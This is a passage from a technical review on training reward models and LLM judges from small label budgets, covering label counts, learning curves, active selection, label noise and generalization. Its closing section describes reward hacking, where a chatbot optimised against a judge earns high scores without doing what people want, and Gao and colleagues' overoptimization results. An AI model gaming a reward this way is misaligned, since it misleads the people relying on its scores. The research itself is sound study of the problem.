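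The test of LENS started with 1,000 real pairs. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the newly trained reward model picked one, and a larger reward model scored the pick. Expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20 on general chat and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. Generating extra responses as text and labelling them with another reward model reached only 1.93 and 1.23, and took 3.6 hours instead of 0.2. The labelling model had been trained on over 100,000 pairs.

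More real labels still helped far more than synthetic ones. Expanding 100 real pairs fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real pairs scored 1.43 without expansion. A reward model did all the scoring, so these tests don't show how often the result agrees with people. Tao and colleagues also didn't compare it with a zero-shot judge, and someone with 100 labels would need that comparison before training anything.

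### ThinkPRM: checking the steps of a solution

Some reward models, called process reward models, judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Training one usually requires people to label every step, and the standard dataset, PRM800K, contains about 712,000 of these step labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model called ThinkPRM with about 8,000 step labels.

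They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write step-by-step checks of mathematics solutions. They kept a check only if it followed the required format, wasn't too long, and matched the human label on every step. They then trained several models on 1,000 of these checks, using the human labels only to select them.

The count of 8,000 includes only the labels for solutions whose checks were kept. Solutions that QwQ never checked correctly were discarded, but they also needed labels to show that the checks were wrong.

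The results below are F1 scores on olympiad mathematics problems. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms into one number, and random guessing scores 39.1. An output is unusable if it has no clear verdict, often because the model repeated itself or tried to solve the problem instead of judging the solution.

| Model | F1 before | Unusable | F1 after | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51% | 76.3 | 1% |
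| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18% | 73.4 | 1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13% | 87.3 | 2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 8% | 73.1 | 15% |

The smallest model gained 71 points, and much of that must have come from learning to finish a check and state a verdict. But this can't explain all the gains, because QwQ improved by 22 points even though its unusable outputs became more common. A better prompt would have provided some of the gain without training. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for the first wrong step instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 and the untrained QwQ scored 65.4. Compared with those scores, training added about 10 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 8 for QwQ.

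ThinkPRM also did better than a process reward model built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained in the usual way on all 712,000 labels. When the two picked among answers to 86 physics questions, a subject neither had trained on, ThinkPRM was ahead by 8 percentage points, or about seven questions. It uses more computation, because it writes about a page of reasoning, while the usual kind gives its scores directly.

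When Khalifa and colleagues ignored the step labels and filtered the checks by the final verdict alone, they got nearly twice as many training examples but a substantially worse judge. *FreePRM* (2025) uses no step labels, but it performs worse than a model trained on PRM800K.

### Labels, access and gains compared

| Method | Labels used | Access needed | Gain over the same model without labels |
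|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted averages | 12 to 130 per category | Reading and editing attention heads | 5 to 11 points on RewardBench |
| LoRA | 130 | Training add-on weights | 1.6 points on RewardBench |
| Soft prompt | 9,615 replies, three ratings each | Training added input vectors | Alpha up 1.29 from the short rubric, 0.11 from the guideline (Llama 8B, toxicity) |
| GFRIEND | 3,000 pairs | Training the model's weights | 15 points on RewardBench, 32 on medical answers |
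| LENS | 100 to 1,000 pairs | Reading the final internal state | Not measured |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | About 8,000 step labels, plus those on discarded checks | Training add-on weights | 15 points of F1, or 10 from the better prompt |

The gains in different rows aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. GPT-4o scored 87.6% on RewardBench in the activation paper and 80.1% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the set-up alone can change a score by 7.5 points.

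Many of the largest gains came from judges that had been failing in a consistent way, such as preferring the longer summary, using the scale backwards or never reaching a verdict. Such failures take little information to fix. For example, a single reliable label can be enough to tell whether a judge is using the scale backwards. This is probably why a dozen examples can sometimes help nearly as much as a hundred. A small set of labels can correct much less when a judge's mistakes follow no pattern.

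A developer should therefore look at the zero-shot judge's mistakes before adapting it. If nearly all its ratings are 1s and 2s, or it scores far below chance, giving it the full annotation guideline or rewording the question may fix the problem without training. If it still does worse than people, adaptation is worth trying. But confirming a 5-point gain, like the one Qwen got from inserted averages, takes about 630 test labels if exactly one of the old and new judges is right on 20% of pairs.

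## Training a reward model: how accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

A standard reward model takes much less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning, but its scoring layer usually starts with random weights. The model must therefore learn from preference pairs how to turn the language model's internal representations into a score. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of pairs, shows how many labelled pairs this training takes.

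### The 2,000-comparison threshold

The best-known curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they planned, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of the rest.

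With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. Above 2,000 they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger models didn't start to improve much earlier than the small ones.

The models trained on little data needed new comparisons, and repeating the old ones did not help. A single pass over 1,000 pairs updates the weights only a few times, so Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had trained too briefly by making four passes over the same data. The gold model scored the chosen responses no higher than after one pass, but it scored them substantially higher after a single pass over four times as much data.

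The gold model's labels were always consistent, so they were less noisy than human labels. The threshold would probably have been higher with human labels in the same set-up.

### What doubling the data adds

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, measured a learning curve with real human labels. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 points, roughly as much as tripling the data would.

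Increasing the number of comparisons eightfold, from 8,000 to 64,000, added only about 3.3 points of accuracy, or 1.1 points per doubling. Noise in the test labels hides part of the improvement. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). A perfect reward model would then score only 84% against one researcher's labels, and each extra point of true accuracy would add 0.68 points to the measured figure. The 1.1 points per doubling would therefore correspond to about 1.6 points of true accuracy. This calculation assumes that one summary in each pair really is better, which is doubtful when the two are close in quality.

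In a previous project, the labellers' idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers', so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on performance. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves.

These reward models also had a head start, because they began as language models that OpenAI had already trained to write summaries. The curve starts at 8,000 comparisons, so it can't show whether there is a threshold for summaries too.

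### Training first on public rankings

The internet already contains a great many human judgements of text. Readers vote on answers and comments, and Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used these to prepare a model before it received any purpose-made labels. They called this extra stage preference model pretraining:

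1. Train a language model on ordinary text.
2. Train it on millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits.
3. Train it on the small set of labelled pairs for the task at hand.

The experiments covered models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven tasks: the summary comparisons from OpenAI, a test of common sense and five sets of moral questions. When the final stage used only 500 labelled pairs, training first on the public data raised accuracy significantly in models with more than about a billion parameters, but small models gained nothing. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less.

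The public data helped even though Reddit comments have little in common with moral questions. This suggests that the middle stage taught the large models something general about telling better text from worse, which they would otherwise have had to learn from the 500 labels.

The form of the public data also mattered. A model trained on forum rankings that place answer A above answer B learns to give A the higher score. Askell and colleagues instead turned each ranked pair into two comparisons, training the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A" and "bad: B" above "good: B". The model thus learned to recognise whether a verdict fitted a text, rather than learning a fixed ranking of texts. On average, this version did 5 points better than plain rankings when the final stage had 500 pairs, and 2 points better when it had 5,000. This is probably because a forum's ranking can conflict with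 the developer's standard, and the model then needs some of the scarce labels to unlearn that ranking. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this explanation.

They also found an easy way to make more pairs, which is to pair a human-written passage with a model-written one on the same subject and treat the human passage as better. Training on these pairs transferred better to the summary and common-sense tasks than training on pairs of human passages, probably because those tests contain model-written text. Results on the moral questions were mixed.

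### Why the threshold is not a constant

The figure of 2,000 comparisons has become a rule of thumb, but Gao and colleagues, who found it, had doubts about part of their result. They saw no effect of model size, and note that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artefact of their set-up.

In other set-ups, reward models improved well below 2,000 comparisons. Tao and colleagues, who trained a small reward model on a language model's embeddings, got much better results with 1,000 real pairs than with 100. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also found no sign of a threshold in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which reports an experiment similar to Gao and colleagues'. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons, and trained reward models built on Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on 600 to 300,000 of them. Each trained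 model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the picks.

The quality of the picks rose steadily over the whole range, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training runs. Given their spacing, about three of the ten runs used 2,000 comparisons or fewer, which makes a flat stretch at the start unlikely.

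The number of comparisons needed to beat chance therefore depends on what the starting model has already learned and how broad the task is. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models and covered nearly every kind of instruction. A modern base model has learned far more about good answers before training on any labels, and a narrow standard leaves less to learn. The two experiments also measured somewhat different things. Gao and colleagues' threshold appeared most clearly in the loss on held-out pairs, but a reward model that is nearly useless on close pairs can still avoid terrible answers when choosing among thousands.

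### From 10,000 pairs to 40 million

Developers now usually start from instruction-tuned models, but the amount of preference data they add varies widely. HelpSteer2, an open dataset from 2024, has only about 10,000 pairs, but each pair carries far more information than a single choice of the better response, because people rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

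Nvidia trained a reward model for its Nemotron-Cascade chatbots on 82,000 pairs (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). The researchers combined the 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 with 36,000 from a successor dataset, HelpSteer3, after dropping those that people had rated as about equal. The rest included pairs that needed no human labels. To make these, the researchers had a stronger model answer a slightly altered prompt and a weaker model answer the original one. They counted the weaker model's answer as better because it addressed the right question, much as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Asking strong models to write subtly wrong answers on purpose didn't work.

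They trained reward models on several bases and compared them on RewardBench:

| Base model | Overall | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.2% | 89.7% |
| WorldPM 72B | 94.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 46.4% | 46.3% |

Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut the error rate from 8.0% to 4.8%. The smaller models also weighted a response's style more heavily than its overall quality.

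The two Qwen3 rows show that the number of labels can matter little when something else is wrong. Switching on the format for written reasoning cut the model's accuracy from 92% to below chance. Wang and colleagues suspected that their preference data was poorly suited to reasoning models. A developer who gets a result like this should check the set-up before paying for more labels.

WorldPM is a modern version of preference model pretraining. Its developers trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 15 million preference pairs and released it as a starting point for other reward models. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model started from WorldPM scored higher early in training, but one started from the ordinary Qwen model eventually scored a point higher. This fits Askell and colleagues' finding that the benefit of preference model pretraining shrinks as task labels accumulate.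 A developer with 2,000 pairs never gets past the early stage, so WorldPM or a similar model could still be the better starting point.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 to 40 million pairs, is at the high end of the range. One person labelling a pair per minute would need over 200 working years to label 26 million. The developers instead had language models curate most of the data, guided by a much smaller set of pairs that people had checked.

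In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scored nine points higher on average than the one trained on 26 million, which had a different base model. Going from 26 to 40 million pairs is about 0.6 of a doubling, which would add less than a point at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured. Most of the difference must therefore come from the base model or the choice of pairs.

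Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 82,000 pairs, scored 92.0% on RewardBench. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher, 92.9%, in Xie and colleagues' tests as a zero-shot judge with written reasoning and five votes. The two tests may differ in their details, but on this benchmark the main benefit of training was speed. Speed matters a great deal when scoring millions of answers during RLHF, but very little when scoring a few hundred.

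### Choosing which pairs to label

If some pairs improve a reward model more than others, a developer can save labels by picking the useful ones. Active learning picks them with a model that estimates its own uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to choose pairs, using about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

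Thirty open models answered each prompt, and a reward model estimated a score and a margin of uncertainty for every answer. The margin came from an ensemble, a group of small networks that each score the answer, because their scores differ most on unfamiliar answers. Software then chose two of the 30 answers, a language model judge labelled the pair, and the reward model trained on the new label before the next batch.

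An example shows how the choice works. Suppose three answers have these estimated scores:

| Answer | Score | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The InfoMax method picks the comparison whose outcome is least certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that A beats B lies between sigmoid(1.5 − 2.0) = 38% and sigmoid(2.5 − 1.6) = 71%, a range of 33 points. The chance that A beats C lies between 73% and 98%, a range of 25 points, so InfoMax would send A and B to the labeller. Melikidze and colleagues' own method, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest upper estimate of the chance that one answer beats the other. It would send A and C, whose upper estimate is 98%, compared with 71% for A and B.

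They trained a fresh reward model on each finished dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2:

| How the pair was chosen | Answers scored per prompt | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen model against a tiny one, no judge | 0 | 39.0% |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | 2 | 51.4% |
| Two at random | 2 | 56.8% |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 58.7% |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 62.9% |
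| Best and worst after scoring all 30 | 30 | 60.8% |

InfoMax differed from random choice by less than 2 points, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Comparing two good answers, as a developer looking for the best answer would naturally do, did worse than random choice. When two answers are about equally good, the label is close to random and the model learns little from it.

DeltaUCB succeeded because the final test trained a new reward model, and a new model learns well from pairs with a clear difference in quality and a reliable label. Those pairs would barely change the weights of a model that already ranked them correctly by a wide margin. Variety also matters, since always comparing the same two Qwen models guarantees a gap in quality but produced by far the worst reward model.

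Active selection reduced the number of pairs needed to train a reward model by only about a third. Roughly 40,000 actively chosen pairs matched the score from the full dataset without active selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports equal results with as little as one-sixth of the data for chatbots trained directly on the preferences with DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually, and random selection worked fairly well for them.

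An AI judge supplied every label, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save with human labellers, whose mistakes follow different patterns. It also required 30 answers to every prompt, which makes sense when an expert's time costs far more than computation.

For narrow tasks, the difficulty of the pairs can matter more than their number. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained judges to compare two attempts by a chatbot to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. A program labelled the pairs by checking each attempt against a known correct one. On their benchmark, a judge counts as right only if it picks the better attempt both when that attempt is shown first and when it is shown second. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.6% before training and 71.9% after training on 30,000 pairs.

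Accuracy peaked at 30,000 pairs and was lower with 40,000. The sampling method took the most complex tasks first, so larger datasets added easier ones. When Li and colleagues chose 30,000 pairs at random instead, accuracy fell to 67.2%. The best general-purpose reward model they tested, trained on 2.4 million pairs of all kinds, scored 71.2%. For this task, training on 30,000 suitable pairs thus worked about as well as training on 2.4 million general ones. However, the trained judge wrote out its reasoning, so its learning curve may not apply to a standard reward model.

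### Using the strength of a preference

An ordinary label records which response a person preferred, but not by how much. The label is the same whether the rejected answer was slightly less clear or dangerously wrong. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of a preference from other signs, such as a quick decision or agreement among several annotators.

These signs are unreliable across people, because some annotators are quick about everything. *ResponseRank* therefore compares them only within small groups, such as one annotator's labels, and uses only their order. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the annotator decided the first one faster. The reward model gives the preferred response a lead of 1.7 points in the first comparison and 0.5 in the second. The method treats the leads as competitors in a ranking, together with a fixed "anchor"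 of 0, and calculates the probability of the order that the signs suggest:

P(first, second, anchor) = e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + e^0) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42

The loss is −log 0.42, or 0.87. If the annotator had been faster on the second comparison, the required order would be reversed, its probability would be 0.17, and the loss would rise to 1.76. Training would then push the second lead above the first. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it ignores strength. The anchor also keeps the direction right, since a preferred response with a negative lead would rank below 0. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, so a developer can mix pairs with and without signs of strength.

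Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. When they ranked the pairs by how much the four people agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than with ordinary training. The ranking also let the model match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

The other signs helped little, if at all. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because it included the time annotators spent filling in reasons and ratings.

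The method needs 30% fewer pairs, but each pair still needs labels from four people, so cutting 1,000 pairs to 700 still requires 2,800 human judgements. The method is therefore a good way to use repeated labels that a developer already has. The saving isn't evidence that a developer starting without labels should collect four per pair.

These experiments are also another reason not to rely on repeated passes over the data. Accuracy on new pairs from MultiPref was highest after two passes. A third pass lowered it, though it raised the RewardBench 2 score. Wang and colleagues, who trained on 82,000 pairs, got their best results from a single pass.

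### Noisy labels, and how to spread them

Reward models can learn from noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% contradicted the large model's ranking. The results still improved with more data along a curve of the same shape, although the curve fit them slightly less closely.

A third of the labels were wrong, but mostly on pairs whose responses had similar scores, where an error matters less. Under Bradley–Terry, a pair with a score gap of 0.2 gets the wrong label 45% of the time, and one with a gap of 3 only 5% of the time. Errors of this kind also tend to cancel out over many pairs. Human errors often don't, because people share habits such as preferring longer answers, and more labels from the same people then strengthen the habit in the reward model.

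Someone worried about noise could ask several people about each pair and take the majority view. But with a fixed budget this means fewer pairs. A standard approximation from the theory of learning with random label errors puts a number on the trade-off. If each label is right with probability q, then n labelled pairs are worth about:

n × (2q − 1)² perfectly labelled pairs

If each label is correct with probability q = 0.84, as 73% agreement implies, 3,000 pairs with one label each are worth 3,000 × 0.46, or about 1,400 perfectly labelled pairs. With three labels per pair, the same 3,000 labels cover only 1,000 pairs. The majority label is right about 93% of the time, so those pairs are worth 1,000 × 0.74, or about 740. Labelling new pairs is therefore nearly twice as efficient as relabelling old ones. This approximation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that annotators err independently.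 Repeated labels are still useful in the test set for measuring the human ceiling.

A developer must also decide whether to spread the pairs over many prompts or to label many pairs for each. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so a dataset of 3,000 comparisons covered only ten prompts. None of these experiments held the number of labels fixed and varied the number of prompts. The indirect evidence favours more prompts. Pairs that share responses partly repeat one another, as OpenAI found when its reward model overfitted to pairs from the same rankings, and Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that reward models benefit from variety. However, labelling several pairs per prompt saves annotators reading time, especially if the prompt is a long document. For long prompts, two or three pairs each may be a reasonable compromise.

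### What to expect from 3,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 3,000 human preference labels for a new task, one per pair, and sets aside 400 for testing. The published curves give very different forecasts of how accurate a reward model trained on the remaining 2,600 would be.

Gao and colleagues' threshold gives the most pessimistic forecast. They used noise-free labels, and 2,600 human labels that are each right 84% of the time are equivalent to only about 1,200 of those. In their set-up, a reward model trained on that many noise-free labels would still have an accuracy close to chance.

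Stiennon and colleagues' curve is far more encouraging. Going from 8,000 pairs to 2,600 is about 1.6 halvings, which would lower accuracy by 1.8 points. The reward model would then be only about 5 points less accurate than one trained on 64,000 pairs. But this estimate extends the curve well below the range they measured, and it would miss any threshold there.

Aouad and colleagues' range does include 2,600 comparisons. On their curve, a reward model trained on that many gets about 27% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. Doubling to 5,200 would add another 12 percentage points, and a tenfold increase to 26,000 would bring the total to about 64%. With noisy human labels, the developer would probably be lower on the curve.

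A modern instruction-tuned base will probably perform nearer the optimistic end of the forecast, because it is closer to Stiennon and colleagues' trained summarisers than to a plain GPT-3 model. Training can still fail. The ordinary reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 general pairs scored below chance on two tests. Starting from a reward model already trained on millions of public pairs should lower that risk, since preference pretraining helps most when task labels are few.

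The developer can also measure how accuracy grows on their own task by training on 650, 1,300 and 2,600 pairs. If accuracy is still rising steeply at 2,600, more labels are worth buying. A slower rise will be hard to detect, because each doubling adds about one point at Stiennon and colleagues' rate, and accuracy measured on 400 test labels has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The developer splits all 3,000 labelled pairs into five parts by prompt and trains five reward models, each on four of the parts and tested on the fifth. Every label then serves once as a test label, which cuts the margin of error at 80% agreement to about 1.4 points if the pairs come from different prompts. The result is an average over the five models, so it measures how well the training method works with 2,400 pairs.

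The same 3,000 labels can also be used to test a zero-shot judge and a judge given a rubric that was written without the labels. If the reward model is no more accurate than those judges, training it has only made judging cheaper.

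## Whether a judge built from few labels holds up on new cases and under optimisation

A reward model can agree with people's preferences on held-out pairs and still fail on new kinds of request or once a chatbot trains on its scores, so each risk needs its own test.

### Trained on one kind of case, tested on another

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built reward models on LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from early 2023. They trained them on about 650 pairs of one kind, roughly as many as a small budget allows, and tested them on another kind, for 69 combinations of training and test data.

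Many results looked encouraging. A model trained on Python programming picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, and one trained on easy visual puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. But LLaMA often did well on the new cases without any training, simply by picking whichever response it rated more probable. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured what training added:

gain = (accuracy after training on the other kind − accuracy without training) / accuracy after training on the target kind

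Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 varied combinations of training and test data on which ordinary training had transferred badly. LoRA training averaged 94% on these tasks when the training and test pairs were of the same kind, but gained only 4%, out of a possible 48%, when they were of different kinds. Demonstrations in the prompt gained 1%. The best method, finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, gained 12% but was still near or below chance on six of the 15 combinations. Because they chose hard combinations, these averages exaggerate how often transfer fails. They do show that a judge can score 94% on held-out pairs and still have learned almost nothing useful for the next task.

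Newer models and ordinary preference data give a milder picture. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B on three public datasets of helpfulness preferences and tested each model on all three:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
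| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored about 12 points lower than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, which scored 72.6%. That gap is about half of the latter model's advantage over guessing. This comparison, down the column, is fairer than the one across the first row, where the HelpSteer3 model's score falls 18 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. Part of that fall occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, even for the model trained on it.

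Le and colleagues made 24 such transfers, half between helpfulness datasets and half between harmlessness datasets. The average loss was 5.2 points. The helpfulness transfers averaged about 8 points, which implies an average of about 2 for the harmlessness transfers, perhaps because the harmlessness datasets share a simpler standard.

A small reward model can do much worse on a new dataset than its held-out accuracy suggests. One built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 74.0% on HelpSteer3, only five points below the larger model, but 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing.

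The three datasets differ in many ways, so the cause is unclear. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. A developer whose new cases differ in only one respect would probably lose less. The training sets contained thousands of pairs, and Le and colleagues didn't vary their size, so the results don't show whether a model trained on a few hundred pairs would transfer better or worse.

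Prompted judges need the same test, because a rubric written from a few dozen pairs can also fail when used with a different model. One such rubric raised Qwen3-32B's score on RM-Bench but lowered Qwen3-14B's.

### What the judge learned instead

Clymer and colleagues tested reward models trained on ordinary instructions with prompts that mention a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would have earned $100. The models often favoured the disobedient answer. Because people on the internet generally want $100, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recognise a plausible internet persona rather than to judge whether the response followed the instruction.

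Their figures give this some support. Across all the tests, the trained model was right 66% of the time but agreed 70% of the time with the rule "pick the response the untrained model rates as more probable". Probability may not be the cue itself, though. If it were, models should have relied on the rule most when it worked well in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two.

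Reliance on length was particularly hard to correct. In one combination, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. The model still chose short responses even when 65 of its 650 training pairs were of the same kind as the test pairs. A model using the same shortcut would score well on the length test in PreferenceHack.

Formatting and tone cause similar problems. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the part of RM-Bench where the correct answer has the plainer style. Some benchmarks also let a judge score well by following such cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the labels. In the safety subset, one kind of apologetic refusal predicted the label correctly every time it appeared. Length and formatting were the main cues in another subset, but the search found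 no usable cue in the subset on following precise instructions.

Removing a single cue isn't a reliable fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that training pressure can shift from length to related cues, such as flattery or a confident tone.

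A developer can check for these cues using labels already collected. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from human votes by selecting pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that always picks the shorter response would get every pair in this test right, so the developer also needs to look at the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs.

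Labels from another model bring that model's mistakes with them. This matters for small budgets because it is tempting to train a small judge on the few human labels and have it label thousands of pairs for a larger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from weak ones. Their measure was the share of the accuracy gap that the strong model recovers:

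gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's score and the score they would have reached with true labels. On the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of that gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and true labels would have given 70%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would score 61%.

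When teacher and student differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about five more percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that peak requires true labels. When Le and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, the Llama students beat their teachers on all three helpfulness datasets, but the Qwen students did worse than theirs on two.

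### Where transfer works, and how to improve it

Judges transfer more easily when the standard stays the same and only the difficulty changes. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human-checked solution steps from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5. They then used the models to choose among solutions to problems of every level.

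The method was weighted voting, in which a language model writes many solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the final answer with the highest total score is chosen. This beat a plain majority vote, including on levels 4 and 5, where the reward model had no training labels. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all levels. A majority vote over 256 solutions reached 46.0%, though the larger number of solutions may explain part of the difference.

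Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because an invalid step is invalid at any level, and checking a step is often easier than finding it. A developer who labels short legal summaries and then judges long contracts has less reason to expect it to work, because readers may want different things from longer documents.

The easiest improvement is to label a few cases of each kind the judge will evaluate. For most of the combinations Clymer and colleagues tested this way, replacing 6 of the 650 training pairs with pairs of the target kind completely changed the result. The length shortcut was the exception. It therefore makes sense to spread a set of 300 labels over all the expected kinds of request, even if some kinds get only five or ten.

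Training can also keep the model closer to where it started. Le and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the average squared difference between the final internal states of the trained model and those of a frozen copy, measured over the response's tokens. They set λ to 0.0001. When the Llama model was trained on a weak teacher's labels for HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the penalty raised its score from 54.4% to 61.2%, matching the model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels. On the same transfer, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59.4% to 56.8%. They didn't combine the penalty with human labels, so its value with such labels is uncertain.

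To measure transfer, a developer can hold out a whole kind of case instead of random pairs. If the labels cover emails, summaries and code reviews, the developer can build a judge from two of these and test it on the third. The result gives a rough idea of how well the judge will do on a fourth kind.

A milder test, which needs no new labels, is to reword the responses in an existing test set. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase every response or translate it into French or Spanish. The better response should remain the better one, so a large drop in accuracy means that the judge depends on wording. Cruder changes, such as replacing some words at random, are harder to interpret because they can also make a good response worse. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which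 random replacement cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

### How optimisation creates new cases

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores also creates new cases, because the chatbot's answers change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want, as an example of this change. Training leads the chatbot to answers for which the comparisons provide little evidence of quality, so a high score may be wrong.

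Researchers measure how far the model has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer)), over answers from the new model

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

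Gao and colleagues, whose gold model played the part of the human labellers, tracked the true reward as this distance grew. The trained reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed:

true gain = d(α − βd)

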